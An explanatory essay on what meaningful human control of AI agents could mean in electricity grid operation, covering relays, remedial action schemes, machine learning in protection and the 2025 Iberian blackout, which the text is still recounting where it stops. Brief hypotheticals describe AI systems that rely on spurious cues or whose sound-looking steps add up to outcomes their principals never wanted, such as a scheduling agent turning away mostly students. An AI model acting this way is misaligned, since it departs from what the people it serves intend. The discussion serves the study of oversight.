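# Human control of AI agents in electricity grid operation: where a line could be drawn

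## How a power grid is run, and what human control means

An electric power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that produces electricity and carries it to customers. A system operator is the organisation that runs the transmission grid and keeps supply and demand in balance. It relies on people in a control room and on automatic devices, many of which act before anyone could notice a problem. AI agents, a newer kind of software, are now reaching these organisations. An agent runs on a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, and can plan steps, call tools and start actions itself. Proposals to limit such agents often require that a human stay in control. What this could mean on a grid depends on how people and automatic devices already share the work.

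### Balance, frequency and voltage

The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes each large interconnected grid as essentially one machine. Its conventional generators all turn in step. Battery capacity is growing fast, but large quantities of electricity are still hard to store economically, so power stations have to produce electricity as customers use it. If a station fails, customers keep drawing the same power, and for an instant the missing energy comes from the spinning mass of the remaining generators, which slow down.

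The slowing lowers the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. The target is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, and large swings can damage turbine blades. FERC compares frequency to the water level in a tank, with generation flowing in and demand flowing out. Because frequency is nearly the same across the grid, the loss of one large generator in Kentucky can lower it from Miami to Toronto. The control-room operator, the person on shift who watches the grid and orders actions on it, can therefore tell from the frequency that there is a shortage or a surplus, but not where.

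Active power, measured in watts, is the part of the flow that does work, such as turning motors, heating ovens and lighting rooms. The balance between its production and its use sets the grid's frequency. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at a given point, varies from place to place and depends heavily on a second kind of power, called reactive power.

Reactive power, measured in volt-amperes reactive, flows back and forth each cycle between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of lines, transformers and motors, and does no net work. The grid needs it to hold voltage steady. It is hard to send over long distances, so a city can run short of it even when the grid's frequency is normal.

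Voltage that falls far enough can collapse uncontrollably, and voltage that rises too high can cause current to arc across insulation. Lightly loaded lines add reactive power to the grid and heavily loaded lines absorb it, so low voltage tends to be a problem when demand is high. Operators raise voltage by switching in capacitors and lower it by switching in reactors.

### The single-failure rule

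Equipment fails without warning. Its share of the power then moves at once to other equipment, because alternating current spreads over every available path and operators have no valve to direct it. Operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires them to run the grid so that the sudden loss of its most important generator or line would leave everything else within emergency limits. After a real loss, they generally have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could withstand another. Some areas also guard against two simultaneous losses, for instance where two lines share a tower and one lightning strike could disable both.

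*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a training-simulator case in which three parallel lines join two substations. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of the load they can bear without overheating. Every reading is within limits. But if either line trips, the other would carry both loads, about 140% of its limit, and its protection would disconnect it too, which could start a cascade. An experienced operator does that sum mentally. The software also models the rest of the network, and calculates an overload of 34.8% instead of 40%. Either way, the grid already breaks the rule that it must be able to withstand the loss of any one line, so someone has to act before anything goes wrong.

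### In the control room

Even a small or mid-sized transmission company receives thousands of measurements of voltage, flow and switch position every few seconds. Some of them are wrong. For example, the meters at the two ends of a line may give conflicting readings, or a breaker may be reported as open while current flows through it. State estimation turns these imperfect measurements into one consistent picture of the grid by calculating the set of voltages and flows that obeys the laws of circuits and best fits the readings.

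Contingency analysis starts from that picture. The software removes one element, recalculates the flows, notes any limits they would break, then puts the element back and moves on to the next. For the western North American grid, a single run may cover more than 9,000 cases. US reliability standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, but most companies run one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if a calculation fails. When a case has no solution, staff treat it as a possible voltage collapse until they can show that it is a modelling error. The method is incomplete because it assumes that the grid passes smoothly from its state before the failure to its state after it, and it generally does not remove the further equipment that would trip as a result.

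If the analysis shows a violation, a person decides what to do. Anderson and colleagues sort the available measures by cost. Operators first try those that cost nothing: switching a capacitor, changing a generator's voltage setting, or taking a line in or out of service. If those fail, they order a change in generation, which costs money because it moves power stations away from the cheapest pattern of output. Disconnecting customers is the last resort. The operator tests the plan, mentally or on a saved copy of the grid model, and submits it to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the wider region. The order then goes out over the remote-control system, or by voice to a crew who drive to the substation and turn a crank.

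Anderson and colleagues see only a small amount of automation in all this, which is a fair description of the control room. Substations and power stations are more automated, and much of what keeps a grid running in the first moments after a fault never passes through the control room.

### Fixed logic, trained models and agents

The automatic equipment on today's grids is mostly fixed-logic automation, which follows its settings. A protection relay, for example, detects faults by measuring quantities such as current and voltage. When a reading crosses a set value, the relay opens a circuit breaker without human approval. Many relays then close the breaker again after a preset delay, in case the fault was brief, and lock it open if the fault is still there. Unless the hardware fails, an engineer can work out beforehand what the relay will do for any input.

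Trained models learn their behaviour from data. Some only predict or advise. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators recommendations in real time. Other models are meant to control equipment. A report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists HADREC, a scheme for emergency control by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions work best. Such a controller can have a fixed set of outputs, as a relay does, but nobody can look up its response to an unfamiliar situation in a list of settings. A grid's layout also changes as lines go in and out of service, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data. In 2024, Anderson and colleagues gave this as the reason why few, if any, machine-learning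 tools for contingency analysis had reached utility control rooms.

An AI agent chooses the steps as well as the answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) characterises agents as systems that pursue goals by acting, whereas earlier systems only answered or asked permission at each step. An agent told to clear the overload in the three-line example might read the contingency results, run studies of several switching plans, look up the written procedure and draft an order for the operator. If it were connected to the controls, it might also send the order. The power industry already has some field experience with such tools, and *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports on a conference panel about it. What an agent can do to a grid depends on the tools it can use, and people can give it more tools without changing the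 model.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on weapons that select their own targets. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, credits Article 36, a British non-profit group, with coining it. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats in Geneva, the group pointed out that having a person "in the loop" guarantees very little, because the term also covers someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else.

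The memo also covers the opposite case, where people have some control although nobody is involved at the last moment. Certain artillery munitions search an area for the heat of a vehicle engine and strike the first match. The commander chooses the area but not the target, and the weapon searches only for a short time. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can know what else is there, but a loose heat profile may also match a tractor or a school bus. Protection relays work in much the same way. Engineers decide what counts as a fault, which breaker the relay may open and after what delay, but nobody decides on the individual trip.

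*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed the phrase "meaningful human control" into a philosophical account with two conditions necessary for such control. The account builds on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who argue that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

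The tracking condition says that a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match. One example of failure is an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies without error by relying on the snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A grid controller could fail in the same way if it had learned in a simulator where demand always peaked at six in the evening, and gave the right answers by relying on the time of day.

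The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. The condition is not met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The same would be true of a software vendor who knew an AI agent's limits but thought its use was the control-room operator's responsibility, and an operator who accepted responsibility but overrated the agent.

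The account leaves open whose reasons count. They might be the user's, the designer's or the legislator's, and a system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad end. In grid operation, Anderson and colleagues contrast engineers, who want to minimise cost and keep customers satisfied, with control-room operators, who put the security of the bulk grid above cost and will disconnect customers to protect it. An agent that minimised cost would track the engineers' reasons but not the operators'.

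Baum and colleagues raise a further difficulty with long sequences of actions. In their example, a secretary agent declines meetings, each for a sound reason, but ends up turning away mostly students, which its principal would never have wanted. Similarly, an agent that corrected every small voltage problem by calling on the nearest generator might use up a region's reserve of reactive power, even though no single step looked wrong.

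### Approval, supervision and settings

Human control can mean that a person approves each action, as when a reliability coordinator reviews a switching plan before anyone carries it out. This gives the person a veto over every action, but it amounts to real control only if they have the time and information to judge what they are approving.

Supervision is a looser form of control in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Automatic generation control, the software that adjusts power plants every few seconds to restore frequency and planned exchanges, runs this way, since operators can see what it is doing and suspend it. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a person may be no use as a supervisor when the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. Attention drifts even when the system is slow enough to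 follow, and Baum and colleagues consider monitoring the hardest part of a supervisor's job to do well for long.

With control through design and settings, people decide before the event. Someone sets what the system may do, within which limits, and when it must hand back to a person, then inspects the record afterwards and revises the instructions. Relay settings are the clearest example. Baum and colleagues want to rely much more on this form of control for AI agents, because approving every step defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing the overall pattern comes too late for some harms. They intend it to complement live oversight, with preset triggers that bring a person back in.

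People in the weapons debate disagree about whether that is enough. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control does not require a person close to the action in time or space, though they doubt that existing military procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. Their view seems right for grids, where requiring a human decision just before each action would rule out the relay. But settings amount to control only if whoever chose them could foresee roughly what would follow. That is realistic for a relay with a handful of thresholds but much harder for an agent with open-ended tools, and that difficulty may matter more than whether anyone is present when the action happens.

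### Red lines

A red line is a limit that may not be crossed whatever the expected benefit. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) applies the term to both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behaviour by AI systems acting on their own. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, warns that meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years. The Inter-Parliamentary Union summarises the call's demand as categorical prohibitions on what people may build or use AI systems to do.

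Most limits in grid operation differ from a red line, which would have to hold even when crossing it would prevent an outage. When the flow on a critical corridor exceeds the limit that guards against cascading failure, operators in US practice have 15 minutes to bring it back within the limit, by disconnecting customers if necessary. They have to weigh the harm of cutting off customers against the risk of a cascading failure before the deadline.

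Grids have long been designed to cut off customers without waiting for a person to decide. Under-frequency load shedding disconnects them automatically, in steps, when frequency falls below set values. The obvious rule that no machine may cut off customers unless a person has decided on it would outlaw this scheme, and a broader ban on any action without human approval would outlaw the relays too. A milder rule, that a person must have chosen the settings, would allow the relays but might also allow many AI agents. Since relays already act without people, it is unclear exactly what a limit on AI agents would forbid.

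## Grid control that acts faster than a person can

Whether a person can take part in a decision depends first on how much time there is to make it. Automatic devices on a grid act in anywhere from a few thousandths of a second to several minutes. In laboratory tests, people take about a fifth of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. A control-room operator needs longer, because the task is harder and new measurements reach the control room only every few seconds, by which time the fastest devices have finished acting.

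### Clearing a fault

When lightning or a falling tree short-circuits a high-voltage line, the current rises to many times its normal value and the voltage there can drop to zero. Nearby generators can no longer send out all their power, so they speed up, and if this continues they fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Even after a protection relay signals a circuit breaker to open, current keeps flowing through an arc between the breaker's contacts until the breaker puts the arc out.

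*The Grid Code* (2025), the rulebook of Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), defines fault clearance time as the time from the start of the fault to the end of the arc. Each site's connection agreement sets the required time. That time cannot be shorter than 80 milliseconds (four cycles of a 50-hertz current) above 300 kilovolts, 100 milliseconds between 132 and 300 kilovolts, or 120 milliseconds at 132 kilovolts and below, though owners may choose to clear faults faster on their own equipment. The chance that any given fault lasts longer than the agreed time must be under 2%.

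The relay accounts for only part of that time. Kasztenny and Rostron, who work for makers of relays and switchgear, describe relays that operate in a few milliseconds. Relays this fast lower the fault current that the breaker can handle. The current in a short circuit starts with a direct-current component that dies away, and the standard breaker rating assumes a relay time of half a cycle. With a faster relay, the breaker has to interrupt the current while more of this component is left. Kasztenny and Rostron think the margins engineers customarily allow may cover the difference.

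Engineers also plan for relay and breaker failures. NESO's target is for protection to trip the right breakers at least 99% of the time. If the main relays do not operate, back-up protection on the higher-voltage connections has to clear the fault within 300 milliseconds. If the relay operates but the breaker sticks, a separate scheme opens the neighbouring breakers and stops the current within a further 200 milliseconds. This disconnects more equipment than the fault itself required, but nobody in the control room has time to choose a different response.

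### Holding voltage

A generator's automatic voltage regulator measures the voltage at the machine's terminals and adjusts the current in its rotor, which raises or lowers the reactive power it produces. After a large disturbance, the equipment that feeds the rotor normally has to reach its highest or lowest output within 50 to 300 milliseconds. To test the regulator, engineers run the generator disconnected from the grid and raise the voltage target from 90% to 100% of normal. Under NESO's rules, the voltage must first reach 100% in less than 0.6 seconds and settle in less than 3 seconds.

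Fast voltage control can worsen slow swings of power between generators, so a power system stabiliser adds a correcting signal to the regulator. NESO caps that signal at 10% of the terminal voltage signal in either direction, whatever the stabiliser's input. This cap is a simple operating envelope, a set of limits within which a controller may act. The owner agrees the stabiliser's settings with NESO before the generator first runs under load. The design must stay stable even if the stabiliser's gain (the strength of its response) triples.

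Wind farms, solar farms, batteries and direct-current links connect to the grid through inverters, whose software controls the current by switching power electronics. The innermost control typically works in milliseconds. For voltage control, people choose a line relating voltage to reactive power, and the inverter follows it. NESO can ask for a target between 95% and 105% of normal voltage and a slope between 2% and 7%, which sets how strongly reactive power responds. With the usual starting slope of 4%, a voltage 4% below target requires full reactive output. If the plant drifts off the line, its controls have to bring it back within 5 seconds. The operator can move the line but does not make the individual corrections.

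### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme protects the wider grid when a piece of equipment is lost, whereas a relay protects the equipment itself. *Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) defines such a scheme as a control system that allows a line to carry power up to its full capacity, some of which operators would otherwise hold back in case another line failed. When the event it is designed for happens, the scheme automatically changes generation or demand, or reconfigures the network.

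In the earlier case of three parallel lines with one out of service, the loss of either working line would overload the last one. Without a scheme, an operator has to reduce the flow beforehand. A scheme could make the original flow acceptable by tripping enough generation to bring the last line back within its limit before the line overheats or its protection disconnects it. The scheme replaces a human precaution before the failure with an automatic action after it. If the scheme is out of service, the operator has to go back to the lower flow. Levitt and colleagues say that such schemes increase reliability but add operating complexity and have limits.

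The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming sends its power west over five high-voltage lines. According to *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (2021), a remedial action scheme (RAS) at the plant's substation monitors those lines and critical parts of the grid across Wyoming, Utah, Idaho and Oregon. The scheme's engineers simulated line failures under various mixes of coal and wind output, and found that disconnecting a combination of coal and wind generation helped keep the grid stable. Such a scheme typically has to act within a fraction of a second when generators might fall out of step, but may have longer when a line is overheating.

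### The time available after a loss of generation

Engineers express the energy stored in a grid's spinning machines as an inertia constant, the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the system's full rated output. A 25-gigawatt system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds stores 100 gigajoules.

Suppose this system loses 2 gigawatts. The machines then give up 2 gigajoules every second, which is 2% of the store. The energy of a spinning mass depends on the square of its speed, so losing 2% of the energy lowers the speed, and with it the frequency, by about 1%. On a 50-hertz grid that is half a hertz each second. The general formula is:

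Rate of frequency change = (lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

(2 GW × 50 Hz) / (2 × 4 s × 25 GW) = 0.5 Hz per second

If nothing responded, frequency would fall to 49.5 hertz, the lower end of NESO's normal range, after one second, to 49.0 after two and to 47.5 after five. Below 47.5, NESO requires power stations to keep running for only 20 seconds, so more of them might then disconnect and deepen the shortage. With half the inertia, frequency would reach 49.0 in one second. Inertia tends to fall as wind, solar and batteries replace conventional generators, because they connect through inverters, which supply no inertia unless designed to imitate a spinning machine.

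The same arithmetic shows how fast the replacement power has to come. If it rises steadily from zero to the full 2 gigawatts, the shortage averages half its original size, so frequency falls at an average of 0.25 hertz per second. To stop the fall at 49.0 hertz, the replacement has to be complete in 4 seconds. If it took 10 seconds, frequency would fall to 47.5 hertz. An operator who telephoned a power station would be far too late in either case.

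The formula leaves out several things that slow the fall in frequency. Some motors, for example, draw less power as they slow down. If demand fell by 2% for each hertz, the reduction would cover half a gigawatt, a quarter of the loss, by 49.0 hertz. Generators and batteries also start to respond within the two seconds. But the grid loses the failed station's inertia too, so the calculation should count only the machines that remain. Other equipment may also trip as the disturbance spreads. The formula gives a single frequency for the whole grid, although frequency can fall faster at first near the lost station.

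### Restoring the balance

A governor measures the speed of a turbine and lets in more steam, gas or water when the speed drops. Batteries measure the grid's frequency directly and change their output through the inverter. A battery can typically deliver its full response in about a second, while turbines take up to about ten. The system operator specifies how much response it needs, and the owner sets the controls to provide it. Engineers can test the controls by feeding them a false frequency signal, which avoids disturbing the grid's real frequency.

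If these responses are not enough, under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers. In NESO's scheme for England and Wales, relays must have disconnected 27.5% of demand by the time frequency falls to 48.6 hertz, and at least 60% by 47.8 hertz. In the worked example, frequency would reach 48.6 hertz after 2.8 seconds without any response. The lost 2 gigawatts are only 8% of the system, so shedding in steps should stop the fall before relays disconnect the full 27.5%. A load-shedding relay can act faster than a turbine, but engineers set it to act only at a lower frequency so that disconnecting customers is the last resort.

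A person can switch low-frequency relays off in advance but cannot veto an individual operation. From 31 December 2026, British network companies must be able to inhibit these relays remotely on NESO's instruction while they restore the grid after a blackout. The grid may run outside its normal limits during restoration, and the relays could disconnect customers the companies have just reconnected.

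Automatic generation control takes over once the first fall in frequency has stopped. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the tools that balancing staff rely on to meet North American performance standards. Power plants may need minutes to reach the output targets the program sends them, so an operator has a realistic chance to notice a problem and suspend the program while it is still adjusting plants.

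Market dispatch is slower still. In many markets, a program calculates every five minutes how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. A person has time to look at the result but may not check it properly. ERCOT, which manages about 1,250 generating units, traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to wrong input data for this program. Some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

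The table compares these layers. The figures for fault clearing and voltage control are NESO's requirements. Those marked "typical" are rough values from engineering practice and vary between installations.

| Layer | What it measures and does | How fast | Who sets it, and how they test it | Where a person can first step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay and breaker | Measures current and voltage; disconnects the faulty equipment | 80 to 120 ms is the shortest clearance an agreement may demand | Grid company and equipment owner; joint commissioning tests | After the trip |
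| Inverter controls | Measure voltage and frequency; change the current | Milliseconds for inner control (typical); up to 5 s to return to the voltage line | Owner, with targets from the system operator; step tests | By changing targets in advance |
| Generator voltage regulator | Measures terminal voltage; changes rotor current | 50 to 300 ms to reach full output; under 0.6 s in the step test | Owner, in agreement with the system operator; step tests | By changing the target in advance |
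| Remedial action scheme | Detects named events; trips generation, load or lines | A fraction of a second where stability is at risk (typical) | Owner, after outside review; periodic functional tests | By arming or disabling it in advance |
| Under-frequency load shedding | Measures frequency; disconnects customers in steps | A few tenths of a second after crossing the setting (typical) | System operator and network companies; test signals at the relay | By inhibiting it in advance, or reconnecting customers afterwards |
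| Governors and batteries | Measure speed or frequency; change power output | About 1 s for batteries, up to 10 s for turbines (typical) | Owner, to the system operator's requirements; false frequency signals | After the first response, by ordering more power |
| Automatic generation control | Measures frequency and exchanges; sends output targets | A new signal every few seconds (typical) | System operator; checks against performance standards | While it is running |
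| Market dispatch | Uses forecasts, offers and grid limits; sets output | Every 5 minutes (typical) | System operator; checks on inputs and prices | Before the order goes out |
| *Comparison: a person responding to an expected light* | Presses a button | About 0.2 s in laboratory tests | | |
| *Comparison: an operator relieving a critical corridor* | Changes generation or disconnects customers | Up to 15 minutes allowed in US practice | | |

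Of the two human figures, the laboratory time includes no diagnosis, and the 15 minutes are a deadline that operators usually hope to beat. A real response falls between the two, which is still too slow for the upper rows, where even a person with perfect reflexes would have no time to find out what had happened.

NESO does not allow power stations with a transmission connection contract to reconnect automatically without its instruction, even though their relays may disconnect them without one. A rule for automatic systems can treat disconnection and reconnection differently because there is usually more time to reconnect something than to disconnect it. Automatic reclosing of lines is an exception.

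### Control through settings

Control of the fast devices begins with a setting study. A distance relay, for example, uses the ratio of voltage to current to estimate how far away a fault is. Engineers simulate faults at different places and choose how far the relay should reach. Typically it trips at once for faults along most of its own line, and after a delay for faults further away, so that the relay nearest the fault can trip first. Engineers call this coordination. Without it, one fault could disconnect several healthy lines.

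No relay setting is ideal for every condition. Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* that power flows, parallel lines and the resistance of the fault can alter the distance the relay calculates. They also describe a trade-off between dependability (tripping whenever there is a fault) and security (not tripping when there is none). Making a relay faster or more sensitive tends to cause more false trips, so someone has to decide whether a missed fault or a false trip would do more harm at that place on the grid.

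In Britain that choice involves more than one organisation. The transmission company specifies the protection needed for its own network, and NESO and the power station's owner agree the settings at the station. Nobody may energise the station's equipment until those settings are final, and the parties jointly carry out commissioning tests. Later changes also need agreement, and the station's staff may not work on certain relays unless the transmission company sends a representative or gives written permission. Once in service, electrical protection takes precedence over operational controls, so an ordinary command from the control room cannot override a relay that detects a fault.

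The North American standard *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets unusually detailed rules for reviewing these schemes. The owner must send the design to the reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it, and must resolve any reliability problem before putting the scheme into service. At least every five years, a planning coordinator checks that the scheme still works for the events it was designed for and does not interfere with other schemes. For most schemes, the planner must also show that the grid would stay stable, within its limits and free of cascading outages if one faulty component triggered the scheme by mistake. The failure of one component must also not prevent the scheme from working.

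The owner must test the scheme's function every six years, or every twelve if its failure could not contribute to a cascade or similar instability. Each time the scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, the owner has 120 days to analyse whether the event should have triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it helped and whether it had unwanted effects. If the analysis reveals a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a plan to correct it.

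This process comes close to meeting the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because named organisations must understand what the scheme can do and answer for it. But their control depends on how well the conditions they studied match those on the grid. The grid may change a great deal between five-yearly evaluations, and a scheme can follow its settings exactly when those settings are wrong for the situation.

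The standard would also be awkward for software that keeps learning. Any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting an existing error counts as a functional modification, which needs a new review before the scheme goes into service. Retraining a neural network would seem to count if it changed when the network tripped a generator. An owner could train a model, freeze it and submit it for review, but a four-month review would be impractical for a model retrained every night.

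### Machine learning in protection and emergency control

Hu and colleagues, a working group of the engineering society IEEE, found two applications of artificial intelligence already in use. The first is a small neural network in a commercial relay. After a fault on one of a line's three conductors, breakers may disconnect only that conductor and then reconnect it. The two live conductors can keep a weak secondary arc burning on the disconnected one. If the breakers reconnect it too soon, the fault returns, and the relay trips the whole line and keeps it disconnected. The network uses the voltage waveform to detect whether the arc has gone out. In one example, this could have shortened the wait before reconnection from 1.2 seconds to 0.5.

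The network has a modest role in this relay because its output is one of several criteria that the relay combines. Others come from conventional calculations based on harmonics and voltage angles, which may still catch an arc that the network misses. Engineers trained the network mostly on simulated arcs, together with many recordings of real ones.

The second application helps people choose relay settings. A utility uses a program that simulates faults, including cases with one element out of service, and searches for the distance-relay settings that perform best. The program combines fuzzy logic with a search method that imitates evolution, so it is better described as artificial intelligence in a broad sense than as machine learning. It runs before the relay goes into service, so engineers can inspect the proposed settings. The relay that uses them still has fixed logic.

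Hu and colleagues class most other uses as emerging, including predicting when voltage will collapse or generators will fall out of step. One obstacle is that faults are rare. The State Grid Corporation of China had around 2,000 faults in a year on 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage line. At that rate, a 100-kilometre line would have a fault about once every three years, far too seldom to train a model on that line's history alone. Simulations can supply more examples, but real faults often look different. Hu and colleagues also argue that conventional relays at least fail "predictably" and are easier for engineers to correct.

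Hu and colleagues also warn that a 99.9% success rate would be too low, because it could cause dozens of errors a day across a large grid. NESO's target is lower, at 99%, probably because the two figures count different things. NESO's target concerns real faults, which are rare and have back-up protection. A relay must also ignore a much larger number of harmless disturbances, and a small error rate on those could produce many false trips. Hu and colleagues do not give the number of decisions behind their estimate, but 5,000 networks making ten decisions a day each would produce 50 errors a day at a 99.9% success rate.

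Researchers have also tried to make remedial action schemes adapt to the state of the grid. *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Setting for Improving Grid Reliability*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes a prototype called TRAST that calculates a scheme's settings from near-real-time conditions, with the Jim Bridger scheme as the test case. *TRAST, Preventative Measures for Real-World Reliability* explains that the team uses machine learning to understand patterns of grid operation and to set arming levels, the conditions at which a scheme becomes ready to act. PNNL worked with the Jim Bridger plant's two owners and used real system data, but *TRAST Accomplishments* reports a demonstration in "real-world use case analysis", not live control of the plant.

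Other work goes further and lets a learned controller choose the emergency action. *Physics-informed Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Generator Out-of-step Protection for Power Systems* describes software trained by trial and error to pick which generators to disconnect when the grid is losing stability. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of generators, so the researchers use masks that draw on the physics of the grid to block unnecessary actions during training. They tested the method on a standard simulated grid with 300 connection points. Because the software learns the masks together with its strategy, they make training easier but don't provide the independent protection of a limit set by an engineer.

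Cassiadoro and colleagues concluded in 2021 that most machine-learning methods proposed for power systems had never reached real use. They attributed this partly to the grid's changing layout and partly to a shortage of realistic data on rare emergencies, particularly data for modelling remedial action schemes. Most of the working uses they found were in forecasting and equipment monitoring, though they also mention a Siemens package for running local networks autonomously. ERCOT's 2025 account is similar. Its working machine-learning tools forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, while faster calculation of secure power flows is only a possible use. Both surveys of the wider field are several years old, so they may not cover newer applications in protection.

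### What "how much is automated" could mean

The share of grid control that is already automatic depends on what one counts. If we count functions, all eight layers in the table can act without a person approving each action. But Cassiadoro and colleagues divide the reliability work of control rooms into nine groups of tasks, such as maintaining reserves and restoring the grid after a disturbance, and people are still responsible for all nine, even where software does part of the work.

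The share of grid actions taken by people depends on what counts as an action. Voltage regulators and governors adjust their output continuously, so if every adjustment counts, the human share is close to zero. If only the opening and closing of breakers counts, the human share is much larger, because people order planned switching for maintenance. Measuring the share by energy instead would give most of the weight to market dispatch, which sets the output of whole power stations, and almost none to load shedding, which may not operate for years and can then cut off power to a large part of a country within seconds.

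No standard measure seems to exist for any of these shares. The British code and the North American standard regulate individual devices and schemes without requiring an overall figure. Some of the data exists, since owners have to analyse every operation of a remedial action scheme, and a company could compare its records of automatic trips with its records of manual switching. That would give the automatic share of breaker operations on one grid, but not how many of those automatic operations a person could have made in time, which matters more for deciding where to require a human decision.

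## When automatic devices made a blackout worse, or stopped one

Blackout investigations are the best public record of what automatic devices do when nobody has time to step in. Investigators use recordings from relays, substations and power stations to work out the order of events, sometimes to within a tenth of a second. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, and in South Australia in 2016, automatic devices turned a local disturbance into a total blackout. In Great Britain in 2019, they first deepened a power shortage and then contained it. In continental Europe in 2006, they halted a collapse that people had caused. Most of these devices worked as people had set them to.

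### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power, and a small part of south-west France lost it briefly. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and took 16 hours to restore it, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors rather than a single root cause. It was the first blackout on the European grid caused by voltage that was too high.

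Voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) describes this as normal on a sunny day, when solar panels near customers meet much of the demand.

From 10:30 that morning, the voltage in Spain varied noticeably, and at times voltage and power oscillated across the grid. Voltage was low during the oscillations, so the control room disconnected shunt reactors, which lower it. The Spanish and French system operators also took the steps in their common protocol for countering oscillations. These worked, but they reduced the flow on the lines and so raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range.

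Spanish control-room operators switch shunt reactors by hand. Connecting them helped steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in service. Operators had no time to connect the other 42%, because a person has to decide on each switching operation and then carry it out.

Power stations could have absorbed the excess reactive power automatically, but many wind and solar plants did not react to voltage. They ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to active power. If such a plant produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power, cutting its output to 50 megawatts means it absorbs only 10 megavars, which raises the voltage even if it is already too high. An inverter that adjusts its reactive power to the voltage, as NESO requires in Britain, would absorb more as the voltage rose. According to UKERC,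 the Spanish plants were capable of this, but nobody required it. The Spanish system operator, Red Eléctrica, had noticed the gap and was waiting for its regulator to approve a new rule.

Conventional power stations did have to help control voltage, but they had to match their reactive power target only 75% of the time. The rule did not specify how they should respond to sudden changes, and it set no financial penalty for missing the target. Some stations did not meet even the 75% requirement, though ENTSO-E leaves open whether they had exemptions.

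Spain also let its grid run close to the voltages at which generators could disconnect. The limit on its 400-kilovolt grid was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, according to Power Magazine. An owner could therefore follow the rules and still have a relay that disconnected the plant at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. Some owners had set their relays lower than the rules permitted.

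T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that shortly before the first big trip, several power plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in total, and the net demand of local networks rose by about 317 megawatts. At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer tripped and Granada lost 355 megawatts of wind and solar power. The voltage rose because that plant had been absorbing reactive power. At 12:33:16 another 727 megawatts of solar power disconnected in Badajoz, and at 12:33:17 another 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnected in Badajoz and four other provinces, bringing the total to 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds. More trips followed, and the losses from 12:33:16 onwards came to more than 3,000 megawatts, according to the panel's full report.

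Each disconnection made the next one more likely. When a relay detected high voltage, it disconnected its plant to protect the equipment. The plant then stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose relays were close to their thresholds. Many small rooftop solar installations also switched off automatically. Voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds.

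Losing so much generation also left the peninsula short of active power. At 12:33:19 its frequency was falling and its generators were dropping out of step with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the trip in Granada, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

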